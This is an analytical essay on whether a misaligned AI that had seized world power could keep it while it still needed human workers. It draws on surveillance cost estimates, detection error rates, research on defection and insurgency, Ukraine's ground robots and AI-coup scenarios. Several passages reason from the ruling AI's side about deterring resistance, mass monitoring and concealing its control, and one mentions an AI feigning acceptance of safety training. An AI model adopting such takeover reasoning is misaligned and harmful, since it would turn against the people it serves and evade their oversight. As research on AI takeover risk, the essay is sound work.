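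In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered universal monitoring as a way to stop someone from destroying civilisation with a future technology. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" that transmitted encrypted sound and video, and the system would scan for signs of dangerous behaviour. *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, an article shared on a mailing list, gives Bostrom's estimate that this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output, at $140 per person. For today's 8.2 billion people, the total would be about $1.1 trillion.

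Analysing what people say might now cost much less. AI models read text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Suppose everyone is awake for 16 hours a day and produces 10,000 tokens an hour, roughly a transcript of someone talking without a pause. Over a year, that makes

8.2 billion × 16 × 10,000 × 365 ≈ 480,000 trillion tokens.

At an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, reading all of this would cost about $48 billion a year, or less than $6 per person. No human secret police could do the same, because it would need almost as many listeners as speakers.

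The result depends heavily on the price per token. A model good enough to understand hints and private jokes might cost more to run, and at $10 per million tokens the total would be $4.8 trillion. Prices are also a poor guide at this scale. The AI would have to process about 15 billion tokens every second, using chips that could otherwise be used to design robots. Surveillance should take up a smaller share of computing power if AI keeps growing, since the number of people barely changes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans.

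The sum also covers only the reading, not the sensors, the networks that carry the data, the extra computing needed for video, or the work of checking suspicions and acting on them. In the dependence period, people would still make and repair much of this equipment, so the AI would need some of the people it was watching to cooperate.

An AI might not have to watch everyone constantly. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which examines how advanced AI could make institutions last for millions of years, argues that a dominant institution could cheaply monitor any potential challengers. On Earth, it might only have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or an institution of similar strength. But the argument assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. An AI that still needed human miners and electricians would also have to detect strikes and sabotage,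 which take far less preparation than building a rival institution.

### When most suspects are innocent

Suppose one person in 10,000, or 820,000 people worldwide, is secretly working against the AI. Suppose also that a detector identifies 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Number of people | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Resisters | 820,000 | 738,000 |
| Everyone else | about 8.2 billion | about 8.2 million |

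Only about one in 12 of the people the detector flags is a resister, even though it is far more accurate than most tests of human intentions could be. Innocent people outnumber resisters so heavily that even a tiny error rate produces millions of false alarms.

This needn't ruin deterrence. If the AI punished everyone it flagged, a resister would face a 90 per cent chance of punishment and a bystander a 0.1 per cent chance. In the earlier formula, with a penalty of 200, not resisting would still be worth about 180. Most people would have a strong reason to obey, even though most of those punished had done nothing. But the AI would have made enemies of 8.2 million innocent people and their families, and lost some of the workers it needed.

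The danger grows if the detector runs continuously. If each innocent person had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being flagged each day, about 31 per cent of them, or 2.5 billion people, would be flagged at least once in a year. But the same people would probably be flagged repeatedly, such as those with unusual habits or a cousin in the resistance. That would reduce the number of people wrongly flagged, but those who were might conclude that obedience wouldn't protect them.

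The AI could make the detector less sensitive, but it would then miss more resisters. Shin Bet faced this problem on the night before the Hamas attack. Connecticut Public's *What went wrong?* (2025) reports that 45 SIM cards gradually became active before the attack. Agents dismissed the signal because a similar number had become active at the same time the year before.

A second test would help more. If it also caught 90 per cent of resisters, and cleared 99 per cent of the innocent people flagged by the first test, about 664,000 resisters and 82,000 innocent people would remain under suspicion. Nearly nine in ten suspects would then be guilty. This works only if the second test makes different mistakes from the first. Another copy of the same AI, looking at the same recordings, would probably flag the same people. A human informer who knew the suspect could supply new evidence, but might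 also lie to settle a score.

The AI could also respond to weak evidence with something milder than prison. Xu mentions that the Venezuelan government identified several million voters who had tried to remove President Hugo Chávez in 2004, and distributed a list of them throughout its bureaucracy. Their earnings later fell by 5 per cent. A penalty like this requires no cells or guards, and an AI that ran the economy could impose it on millions of people at once. Some of them would be innocent and might never find out why they had been denied a promotion.

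More serious suspicions would need somebody to visit a house or make an arrest. If an officer spent a week on each of the 8.9 million people flagged in a single round, the work would occupy about 180,000 officers for a year. That is less than 1 per cent of the 20 million officers the world would have at wartime France's ratio. If the detector flagged as many new people every day, the AI would need more than 60 million officers. Until robots could do the job, those officers would be human, and the AI would have to watch them as well.

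## Could machines replace soldiers, police and officials?

A police officer can refuse an order, warn a suspect or stay at home. Every ruler has had to put up with this, because nobody can guard a palace, collect taxes and run the prisons alone. If machines did all that work, a ruler would no longer need people willing to do it.

### How rulers fall when people stop obeying

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in communist East Germany, where thousands of armed police, soldiers and factory militiamen were waiting. Local leaders couldn't get a clear order from Berlin and held their forces back. A month later, a government spokesman mistakenly announced that East Germans could travel to the West immediately. Crowds gathered at the Berlin Wall, and Harald Jäger, the officer in charge at one crossing, opened the gate when his superiors gave him no useful instructions.

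The Romanian army at first obeyed Nicolae Ceaușescu's orders to fire on protesters. It changed sides on 22 December, and a firing squad executed him three days later.

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to end a regime, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Security forces defected in about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of the successful violent ones, counting only large-scale breakdowns in obedience.

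Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns therefore won without mass defection. Stephan and Chenoweth cite many of the 1989 revolutions, where officials and other civilians may have withdrawn their support while the security forces kept obeying orders. In Leipzig, for example, nobody ordered the troops to shoot, so they never had to refuse.

The article's most striking result is that the odds of success were 46.5 times as high for nonviolent campaigns that saw defections, an estimate based on only 94 campaigns. Odds are not probabilities. A campaign with a 40 per cent chance of success has odds of 2 to 3, and multiplying those by 46.5 gives 31 to 1, or a chance of about 97 per cent. That would still be a very large effect, but Stephan and Chenoweth accept that their data can't establish whether defections caused the success, since soldiers may abandon a government because they can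 see that it is losing.

The wider research is also disputed. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reanalysed the data behind the book version, Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), and found that the book had misreported some results and that others changed under modest adjustments. Chenoweth and Stephan issued corrected tables in April 2026, and Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page lists an August paper in which the two defend the evidence as "surprisingly strong". But this dispute is about whether peaceful campaigns do better than violent ones, and a ruler can fall when soldiers stop obeying, whichever kind of campaign persuades them to.

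Disobedience also takes several forms. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) reports that nonviolent campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, while desertion and switching sides are more common during violent campaigns. Shirking is especially hard for a ruler to deal with, because an officer who arrives late and finds nobody at home may be disloyal or just slow.

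Rulers try to protect themselves from their own forces, for example by creating rival units that watch one another. But *Military Defection* (Dahl, 2016) found that mass defection was more likely where rulers had used many such precautions. This may be why some regimes that look extremely stable collapse within weeks.

### Staff that wouldn't refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this check on rulers. Even a dictator now shares power with soldiers, civil servants and workers. If AI systems loyal to one person replaced them, that person could give orders that human staff would have refused.

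Coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out of the way, so a ruler might need only a modest number of obedient robots to take power, without automating everything first. Once in power, the ruler could replace strikers with AI workers, and then replace loyal supporters, including close allies. Human dictators have to keep their generals and police chiefs content, but a ruler with an AI workforce could eventually stop doing so.

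Davidson and colleagues focus mainly on human coup leaders, such as presidents, generals and the heads of AI companies. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design and strategy, and robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. This scenario is much closer to self-sufficient AI than to AI in the dependence period.

Some of the argument changes if the AI is itself the ruler. A human leader has to make sure the AI is loyal. Davidson and colleagues note that a leader might unknowingly use a misaligned AI that would help a coup succeed and later seize power for itself. In the meantime, soldiers and officials might obey a president who relied on the AI, even if they would never have obeyed a machine directly.

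Safeguards against a coup led by people may not work against a takeover by AI. One proposal is to train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. This could stop an ambitious general, but a misaligned AI might only have pretended to accept the training. A more promising proposal against both dangers is for governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers. An AI trying to take over would then have to win over or disable systems that might not share its goals.

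An AI ruler would also be vulnerable to different strikes than a human ruler. If every tax inspector walked out, copies of the AI could do the paperwork the same day. A walkout at power stations would be much more dangerous, at least until robots could run them. Office workers would therefore lose their bargaining power long before power station workers did.

If the AI automated its police before its mines, it could try to force the remaining workers to stay. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that robot soldiers may follow orders that human soldiers would balk at, and that states may come to need popular support less than they need automated infrastructure. One commenter replies that no number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or displace everyone nearby. Others answer that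 this depends on how willing the ruler is to do so and how much of the economy still needs people.

Both considerations support the commenter's view for an AI in the dependence period. Killing the people around a mine would probably mean killing the miners, and a guard can force miners to turn up but not to work carefully. Neither consideration would restrain a self-sufficient AI.

### Why mechanised armies did worse

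Earlier machines were also expected to make armies less dependent on manpower, but they seem to have made rebels harder to defeat. *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), by the political scientists Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, examines 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Governments won about four in five of those before the First World War but only about two in five afterwards. Lyall and Wilson think the main reason is that armies mechanised, using more vehicles per soldier.

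In the statistical analysis, armies were more likely to lose if they were more mechanised, were occupying a foreign country, or faced opponents with help from abroad. Mechanisation may not account for all of the halving in the success rate over time, however, because nationalism spread and rebels acquired better weapons in the same period.

The proposed explanation is that motorised armies learn less about the local population. Nineteenth-century soldiers marched on foot and got much of their food from the countryside, so they had to deal with local people and learned who was who. A motorised army brings its supplies from its own bases and sees the population mostly from inside vehicles, so it struggles to tell insurgents from everyone else (Kalyvas's identification problem).

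Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004. One was heavily mechanised, while the other had fewer vehicles and spent more time among residents. They argue that the lighter division learned more and used force more selectively.

Later work complicates this account. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, found no relationship between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed from 1989 to 2016, although soldiers in vehicles might be expected to kill more civilians if they can't identify insurgents. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* concludes from two studies of American and British units in Iraq that how commanders use their troops matters as well as how many vehicles they have. That fits the Iraqi aid study, in which reconstruction spending began to reduce violence around the time troops left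 their large bases to patrol on foot.

The explanation applies well to armed drones, which watch people without meeting them, but less well to machines that can talk. A robot on a street corner could speak to every shopkeeper in the local dialect, remember each conversation and compare it with a million others. It could also take reports over the phone, so neighbours would never see an informer talking to it. None of the 286 wars involved such a machine.

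People might tell an AI ruler's robots very little. A villager may confide in a soldier because they have become friends, or because the soldier can overlook a small offence in return. Anyone talking to a robot would know that it might record every word and share it with the others. Some people would talk anyway, out of fear or for money, but the AI would have to work out who was telling the truth.

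### What armed machines could do in 2026

Ukraine's army has a strong reason to replace people with machines, because drones make almost any movement near the front deadly. Its ground robots completed 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Defence Ministry figures in *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026).

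Few of these robots fight. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, reports that in one leading brigade about 95 per cent of their tasks are logistics or evacuation and 2 per cent are combat. Monthly deliveries by the brigade's robots rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later. But mines, drones, gunfire, rough ground and lost connections often destroy them. When one soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, the army lost six robots trying to reach him before a seventh brought him back.

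Armed robots have had some success. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (Noone, 2026) describes how three aerial drones and two ground vehicles with machine guns killed a five-man Russian squad hiding in buildings behind Ukrainian lines. The attack needed no infantry, but human operators controlled all five machines. Russian drones defeated a larger robot attack, described in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026). Axe doesn't expect the defeat to matter much, because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands.

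*Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes a unit of Ukraine's Third Army Corps, which wants to replace about a third of its frontline troops with robots by the end of the year. Human mechanics prepare the unit's robotic vehicles, and human operators drive them. The robots struggle with obstacles and can't clear a building or a trench as infantry can. At least two enemy soldiers have surrendered to them.

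For an AI ruler, that last contrast matters more than firepower. A robot can already accept a surrender, but it can't search a block of flats for someone who refuses to give up. It would often be easier for a machine to destroy the building. That is acceptable to an army attacking an enemy position, but wasteful for a ruler who needs the residents to work.

The operators and mechanics could refuse to work, just as soldiers can. There would be fewer of them, so a ruler could choose them more carefully and pay them better. They would also be further from the people they were acting against. The troops in Leipzig could see the crowd and might have recognised someone in it, whereas an operator in another city would see strangers on a screen. An AI that steered the robots itself would not need the operators, but it would still need the mechanics.

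Policing the world at wartime France's ratio would take 20 million officers. A robot working 135 hours a week would cover the hours of more than three officers working 40, so about 6 million robots might be enough. If production of humanoid robots doubled every year, as in the earlier calculation, manufacturers would pass that total in 2032, four years before they reached 100 million.

Cost probably wouldn't prevent an AI from replacing police with robots. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Six million robots would cost about $760 billion a year at $18 an hour and $42 billion at $1. But the calculation assumes robots that can do everything a police officer does, and Ukraine's experience suggests that current robots are not close to this. If such robots were built, an AI could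 have a robot police force several years before it could stop relying on human miners.

Officials would be easier to replace, since most of their work is reading, writing and deciding. Even so, governments have kept people formally in charge. The decree that allowed Albania's chatbot Diella to become a minister made the prime minister responsible for it.

An Australian welfare system shows what can happen when officials stop checking individual cases. From 2016 it compared people's benefits with their tax records, but it spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, so people with irregular earnings received demands for money they didn't owe. An official looking at one file might have noticed that the person had worked only in the summer. It took protests, lawsuits and a government that could lose elections to stop the system, and in 2020 the government agreed to repay A$721 million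 on 470,000 debts.

### Would the copies stay united?

Replacing human staff with copies of itself would solve an AI's loyalty problem only if the copies stayed loyal to one another. They would have no relatives among the people they policed, and they would start with the same goals. But having the same goals doesn't always mean wanting the same outcome. Copies that all want the world to contain as many data centres as possible can work together, but copies that each want to keep themselves running would compete when only some of them can. This is partly why it is so hard to predict whether AIs would cooperate, a question on which Barnett and Karnofsky disagree.

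The copies might also diverge. One that had policed Lagos for five years would have learned different things from one that had policed Oslo, and some of that learning might change its goals. The ruling AI could prevent this by regularly replacing its officers with fresh copies of the original, but it would then lose some of the local experience that, on Lyall and Wilson's account, makes soldiers on foot so useful. Written records could preserve names and addresses more easily than a sense of who was lying.

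A new model would be a bigger risk than an old copy. To run better robots, the AI might have to train a more capable successor, and it could face the same difficulty its human developers had faced with it. Davidson and colleagues describe how a secretly loyal AI could pass its loyalty on to each new generation. An AI ruler could try this too, but if it didn't fully understand how training had produced its own goals, it couldn't be sure of reproducing them in a successor.

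Even copies that never diverged would differ from a human army in how they responded to orders. Suppose a ruler gives an order to 1,000 units, each with a 5 per cent chance of refusing. Human units might decide independently, in which case about 50 would refuse, but identical copies with the same information would either all refuse or all obey.

| | Units decide independently | Units all decide alike |
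|---|---|---|
| Average number that refuse | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that none refuse | Almost zero | 95% |
| Chance that all refuse | Almost zero | 5% |

Some soldiers in a human army are always disobeying, but the whole army rarely refuses at once. The AI army usually obeys completely, but one time in 20 all of it refuses. If the ruler gave ten such orders and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one total refusal would be about 40 per cent.

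Real soldiers don't decide independently, as Romania's army showed when it changed sides almost overnight. The chance that copies of a misaligned AI would refuse might also be far below 5 per cent, because their orders would come from a system that shares their goals. The example shows only that a long record of perfect obedience would be weaker evidence of safety for an AI ruler than for a human one.

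### One flaw in every machine

The same reasoning applies to accidental faults. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world. The computers failed together because they were all running the same software.

A robot police force that ran on one model could fail in the same way, because of a bad update or a weakness that an opponent had found. Davidson and colleagues think a skilled attacker might be able to seize or disable many military AI systems at once, partly because most of them may be alike. They are writing about coups, but this similarity could also help people resisting an AI ruler. However, the AI would probably be much better than the resisters at finding flaws, and could repair many before they found them.

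The ruler could also use several different models, so that a single flaw would not risk disabling its whole force at once. But models different enough to fail separately might also have different goals, and some of the ruler's own police could become its rivals.

People who were unprepared for a temporary failure might not be able to exploit it. Most of the systems that CrowdStrike's update crashed were working again within days, too soon for a resistance that needed a month to organise. But technicians had to restart many of those computers by hand, and in the dependence period, an AI whose machines had all stopped might also need people to switch them back on.

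## Would permanence and alienness make an AI the worst-placed occupier?

Surveillance and robots might make an AI harder to overthrow than any human ruler, but people might also have more reason to try. An AI might never leave, so they would gain nothing by waiting for it to go, and it would have less in common with them than any foreign army does. These two claims need separate tests, because a ruler can be permanent without being alien, and vice versa.

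### How much does it matter whether the rule ever ends?

A simple model shows why the length of a ruler's stay matters. Suppose each year of freedom is worth 1 to people, a revolt costs them 3 whether or not it succeeds, and they discount later years at 5 per cent a year. If the ruler would otherwise stay for *L* years, winning is worth

*V* = (1 − 1.05^−*L*)/0.05,

and a revolt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least 3/*V*.

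| Ruler would otherwise stay for | Value of winning | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.3 | 69% |
| 10 years | 7.7 | 39% |
| 40 years | 17.2 | 17% |
| Forever | 20 | 15% |

People should be willing to resist at much worse odds if a ruler would stay for 40 years than if the ruler would leave in five. But extending the rule from 40 years to forever barely changes the odds they should accept, because most of the loss they care about comes in the first few decades. By this reasoning, an AI would be only slightly worse placed as an occupier than a long-lived empire. The difference would be larger if people cared about their great-grandchildren's freedom as much as their own.

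In the model, an AI that ruled permanently could also avoid revolt altogether by keeping people's chance of success below 15 per cent. Fighting then wouldn't be worthwhile, however long the AI meant to stay.

### What happened to empires

*From Empire to Nation-State* (Wimmer and Min 2006) includes the colonies and annexed territories that Edelstein leaves out. Most data on war cover only independent states, which as late as 1900 governed less than half the globe. Wimmer and Min divided the world into about 150 territories by 2001 borders. They recorded when each territory joined an empire, when it became a nation-state, and when wars broke out there between 1816 and 2001. They counted 484 wars with more than 1,000 battle deaths, including 109 in which people tried to secede.

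Wars broke out about twice as often around the time an empire took over a territory as in the decades that followed. Wars of conquest faded after about 40 years. Wimmer and Min describe an "imperial peace" after that, with occasional rebellions over taxes or traditional rights. Fighting increased again 70 to 100 years after the takeover, and almost half of the wars in this second peak were nationalist attempts to secede.

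This pattern suggests that people get used to permanent rule over two or three generations rather than resisting it more and more. The pattern would still be a problem for an AI that needed human workers, because the ten years of dependence implied by Cotra's forecast would fall entirely within the violent early decades. But the early peak partly reflects empires fighting to take territory, and an AI might seize power without a long war. The count also leaves out strikes, sabotage and any revolt with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths.

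Empires governed roughly half of the world's land in 1816 and none of it by 2001, by Wimmer and Min's count, which excludes informal empires. New nation-states appeared in waves, each following a crisis in a major empire, from the Spanish empire in the early nineteenth century to the Soviet Union in the early 1990s. In *Waves of War* (2012), Wimmer finds that nationalists won where the balance of power allowed it, often with help from new nation-states nearby.

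An AI that ruled the whole world would have no free neighbours to help rebels or set an example. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. Under a world ruler, people could compare their lives only with the past. The world's median age is about 31, so if that stayed the same, about half of the people alive after three decades of AI rule would have been born under it.

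Some annexations have lasted. The United States annexed Hawaii in 1898 and gave native Hawaiians citizenship two years later. In 1959 the islands' voters overwhelmingly approved statehood. France declared Algeria part of France in 1848, but denied most Muslims there full citizenship for about a century. Algerians began a war of independence in 1954 and won it in 1962.

The two cases differ in other important ways. For example, immigrants already outnumbered native Hawaiians by 1898. But the cases suggest that people find permanent rule easier to accept if they can become full members of the ruling nation. An AI has no nation for people to join. It could instead offer them a real share in government, but it would have to give up some of the control it had seized.

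### A ruler that doesn't tire

France lost Algeria although its army was winning. By 1960 French troops had broken up most of the guerrilla units inside Algeria, but voters in France wanted the war to end, and in January 1961 they approved Algerian self-determination in a referendum. Guerrillas often aim for this result. They are too weak to defeat an occupying army in battle, so they wear the occupier down by inflicting small losses over a long period, as the political scientist Robert Pape explains in *Dying to Win* (2005).

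An AI would have no voters or soldiers' families to wear down. It would also avoid the crises that follow a dictator's death, which Caplan considers by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But *AGI and Lock-in* also mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if ageing were eliminated. If that's right, most dictators lose power for other reasons, so not ageing would be a modest advantage.

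Occupiers also leave when a territory isn't worth what they spend to hold it, and an AI could reach the same conclusion about a particular mine or region. Wrecking transformers and stealing chips would delay its robots, but people couldn't defeat it just by refusing to give up. They would have to destroy equipment faster than the AI could replace it, which would get harder as the robots multiplied.

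### Could an AI's rule last for millions of years?

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could allow an institution to pursue the same goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Human institutions change partly because each generation has its own idea of what the founders wanted. An AI institution could store whole minds that understood its original goals and restart them whenever it faced a difficult decision.

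Digital storage also makes it possible to correct errors. If each copy of a piece of data independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, using the version that most copies share cuts the chance of an error to about 0.03 per cent with three copies and about 0.001 per cent with five. If the institution kept copies all over the world, no local disaster could destroy them all. A huge asteroid or volcanic eruption might fill the sky with dust for years, but an AI civilisation could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared.

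Even perfectly stored minds might change their goals as they learned about the world. To prevent this, Finnveden and colleagues suggest regularly resetting AI workers and having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies, give them the arguments in different orders and see whether they agreed. If preventing change was important enough, it could forbid new philosophy or stop technological progress.

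The argument depends on the strong assumptions that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, that its AI staff share its goals, and that it needs no human workers. Finnveden and colleagues are also unsure about cybersecurity, since a single hack might do worldwide damage if power is very centralised. They explicitly leave aside whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover, so applying their argument to a misaligned ruler is an inference.

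During the dependence period, an AI would need better robots to free itself from human workers. If it stopped technological progress for fear of building a successor with different goals, it would go on needing people.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could get round this by first making itself stable enough to last a few decades, then using that time to work out how to last for centuries. A misaligned AI might therefore become a permanent ruler only after it had stopped needing people. Until then, people would have some reason to doubt that its rule would last, and so to think that resistance could succeed.

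### Revolt or resignation?

If people came to believe that AI rule would never end, they might fight desperately or give up. Pape notes that an occupier is sometimes so much stronger than the population that even minimal organised resistance never starts. When guerrillas fight and fail, their leaders must either accept the occupier's rule or turn to more extreme methods.

Pape regards suicide attacks as one of these last resorts. His data include 14 cases in which a community rebelled against a democracy whose majority had a different religion. In seven, the rebels won concessions without suicide attacks. In the other seven, the government made no concessions or quickly withdrew them, and the rebels began suicide campaigns. The rebels who began these campaigns still had hope, because they thought a democracy would give way if they killed enough of its citizens. An AI has no citizens to kill,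 so people in the same position might think no method left could work.

People have also fought with almost no hope. In April 1943, after Germany had sent most of the Warsaw ghetto's inhabitants to their deaths, several hundred Jewish fighters began an uprising and held out for nearly a month. They expected to die whether they fought or not. In the earlier model, people in that position lose almost nothing by revolting, so even a tiny chance of success justifies it.

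An AI could therefore expect people to resign themselves to its rule only if they believed that obeying would keep them alive. If they thought the AI would kill them once its robots were ready, despair would make them more dangerous.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* provides indirect evidence that belief in an AI's powers can make people hold back. In these 2026 experiments, participants could take a guaranteed reward or give it up for a larger prize, which they received only if a predictor had already foreseen that choice and set the prize aside. Participants were more likely to give up the guaranteed reward when the predictor was an AI than when it was a random generator. People who thought an AI ruler could foresee a conspiracy might similarly never start one.

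But the effect depended on the results participants got. In a five-round version, the AI always predicted that one group of 101 participants would take the guaranteed reward. Over the rounds, more and more of them took it, presumably because leaving it had gained them nothing. People under an AI ruler might likewise become bolder if caution never improved their lives.

### Do people obey alien rulers less?

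Alienness could be a problem even for a ruler who was about to leave. In *The Legitimacy of Alien Rulers*, Horne, Ben-Nun Bloom and colleagues (2016) designed a laboratory experiment to separate the effect of being alien from a ruler's other characteristics. They compared how far American and Israeli college students complied with native and alien rulers, and tested whether the power to punish made up for being alien. The students complied less with alien rulers, and the power to punish did not close the gap.

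Punishment may have had some effect even though it didn't close the gap. Experimenters can impose only mild penalties on students, whereas an AI could cut off someone's electricity or send them to prison. Hechter, one of the researchers, theorizes that foreigners can earn legitimacy by governing well, but a laboratory session is too short to test this. The result is therefore better evidence that alien rulers start at a disadvantage than that they can never overcome it.

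### Religious difference and suicide attacks

Pape distinguishes "kindred" occupations, in which rulers and ruled share many social characteristics, from "alien" ones, in which they share few. In his theory, the less they share, the harder people resist, partly because they are more afraid that the occupier will permanently change their way of life, even if it plans to leave.

He thinks religion usually matters more than language during an occupation, because people can learn the occupier's language without giving up their own but can rarely belong to two religions. A religious difference also makes it easier to see the enemy as evil and to honour dead attackers as martyrs. It may lead even people who aren't religious to see the occupier as an outsider.

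To test the theory, Pape examined 58 cases between 1980 and 2003 in which a democracy controlled another national community's homeland. He predicted a suicide campaign only where there was both a rebellion and a religious difference, and was right in 49 cases. When he also took concessions into account, he was right in 56. In the Los Angeles Times in 2010, he used data on more than 2,200 attacks to argue that foreign occupation, not religion, was the main cause of suicide terrorism. Of the 32 suicide attackers in Lebanon in the 1980s whose ideology he could identify, 22 were communists or socialists.

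Pape uses "occupation" loosely. Filote, Potrafke and Ursprung (2015), in *Suicide Attacks and Religious Cleavages*, point out that only two of his 58 cases were foreign military occupations, and the other 56 were minorities living within a democratic state, such as the Tamils in Sri Lanka. Duck of Minerva's *Time to Put Dying to Win Out to Pasture* (2013) objects that grouping such different situations reveals little about what causes suicide attacks.

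*Do Foreign Occupations Cause Suicide Attacks?* (Collard-Wexler, Pischedda and Smith, 2014) separated foreign occupation from a state's control of a group seeking independence or autonomy, and found that only the first had a strong and consistent effect on suicide attacks. According to Filote and colleagues, it also found that religious difference mattered only when the occupier was foreign.

However, Collard-Wexler and colleagues explain their main result by the targets available to attackers, rather than by how alien foreigners seem. They argue that suicide attacks are worthwhile for attackers when a target is well protected but within reach, and that such targets are more common in foreign occupations. An AI's data centres might fit that description, since many are near cities and would have guards.

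Other studies give religious difference a smaller role. Filote and colleagues examined 141 conflicts between 1981 and 2010 and found no reliable link between religious difference and suicide attacks, which often killed people of the attackers' own religion. Wade and Reiter, in *Does Democracy Matter?*, found only limited evidence that democracies with more religious minorities suffered more attacks. *A supply-side view of suicide terrorism* (Piazza, 2008) found that both foreign occupation and religious diversity predicted suicide attacks, but that democracies were no more likely to be targets than other states.

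The evidence that foreign occupation provokes suicide attacks is therefore stronger than the evidence that religious distance does. Neither finding shows how many people would take part in ordinary resistance, such as working slowly or hiding a fugitive, because suicide attacks are rare and need very few people.

### Would an AI seem like a foreigner?

By Pape's reasoning, an AI would be about as alien as a ruler could be. Nobody can become an AI in the way that a person can convert to an occupier's religion. It would share no family or faith with anyone, and if it wanted land for data centres and electricity for chips, it would compete with people for things they need.

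But an AI would lack much of what makes foreign rulers threatening. It has no ancestral claim to anyone's land and no settlers to house there. It would have no religion to spread. It could speak like a native anywhere and follow local customs more closely than a colonial official would. Nationalists want rulers from their own people, and an AI would be an outsider everywhere. But it also wouldn't belong to a neighboring rival group, and that neutrality is much of what Genoa's feuding families wanted in a foreign magistrate.

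People's reactions may also depend on how an AI presents itself. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, reports that people can see more or less authority in an artificial agent depending on how they interpret it socially, even when its abilities stay the same. People may also apply stereotypes about human leaders to AI. An AI might therefore seem less alien if it had a local name and accent, at least until people thought about who was speaking.

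Some people may reject an AI however familiar and capable it becomes. *Competent but Rigid* (2023), a study of people making group decisions with an AI, reports that several participants didn't want it as an equal member even if the technology became extremely good, and suggests that prejudice against AI might be part of the reason. These participants would probably be even less willing to accept an AI as a ruler.

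### Would a common ruler unite people?

An AI that seemed equally alien to everyone might unite its subjects. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) reports six studies with 3,312 participants. The results supported the idea that people see racial and religious differences as less important when they are more aware of robot workers. In a newspaper commentary, the researchers compare this with the film *Independence Day*, in which humanity puts aside its differences to fight invading aliens.

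But the same study also found that countries facing the fastest automation had high levels of prejudice against outsiders, according to IFOW's summary. The researchers think that people who see robots replacing human workers may feel solidarity with everyone affected, while people who see jobs gradually disappear for no obvious reason may resent others competing for those that remain.

An AI ruler would therefore have a reason to stay out of sight. If it governed through software and local officials, people might blame the officials, or one another, for its decisions. Robots on every street would constantly remind people of what they had in common.

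People could also feel a common humanity without revolting together, and sharing a foreign ruler has often failed to unite people. In British India, Hindu and Muslim politicians both wanted the British to leave but disagreed about who should govern afterwards, and hundreds of thousands of people died when the country was partitioned in 1947.

Wimmer and Min found a similar pattern across the world. For more than a century before territories became nation-states, non-secessionist civil wars broke out in an average of 0.4 per cent of them each year. Just after they became nation-states, the rate rose to nearly 2 per cent. Wimmer and Min attribute the rise to groups beginning to fight over which of them the new state belongs to.

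An AI that convinced people it would never leave could keep them from fighting over who would govern after it. It could still set them against one another by favouring some groups, but they would have one less reason to fear each other more than they feared the AI.
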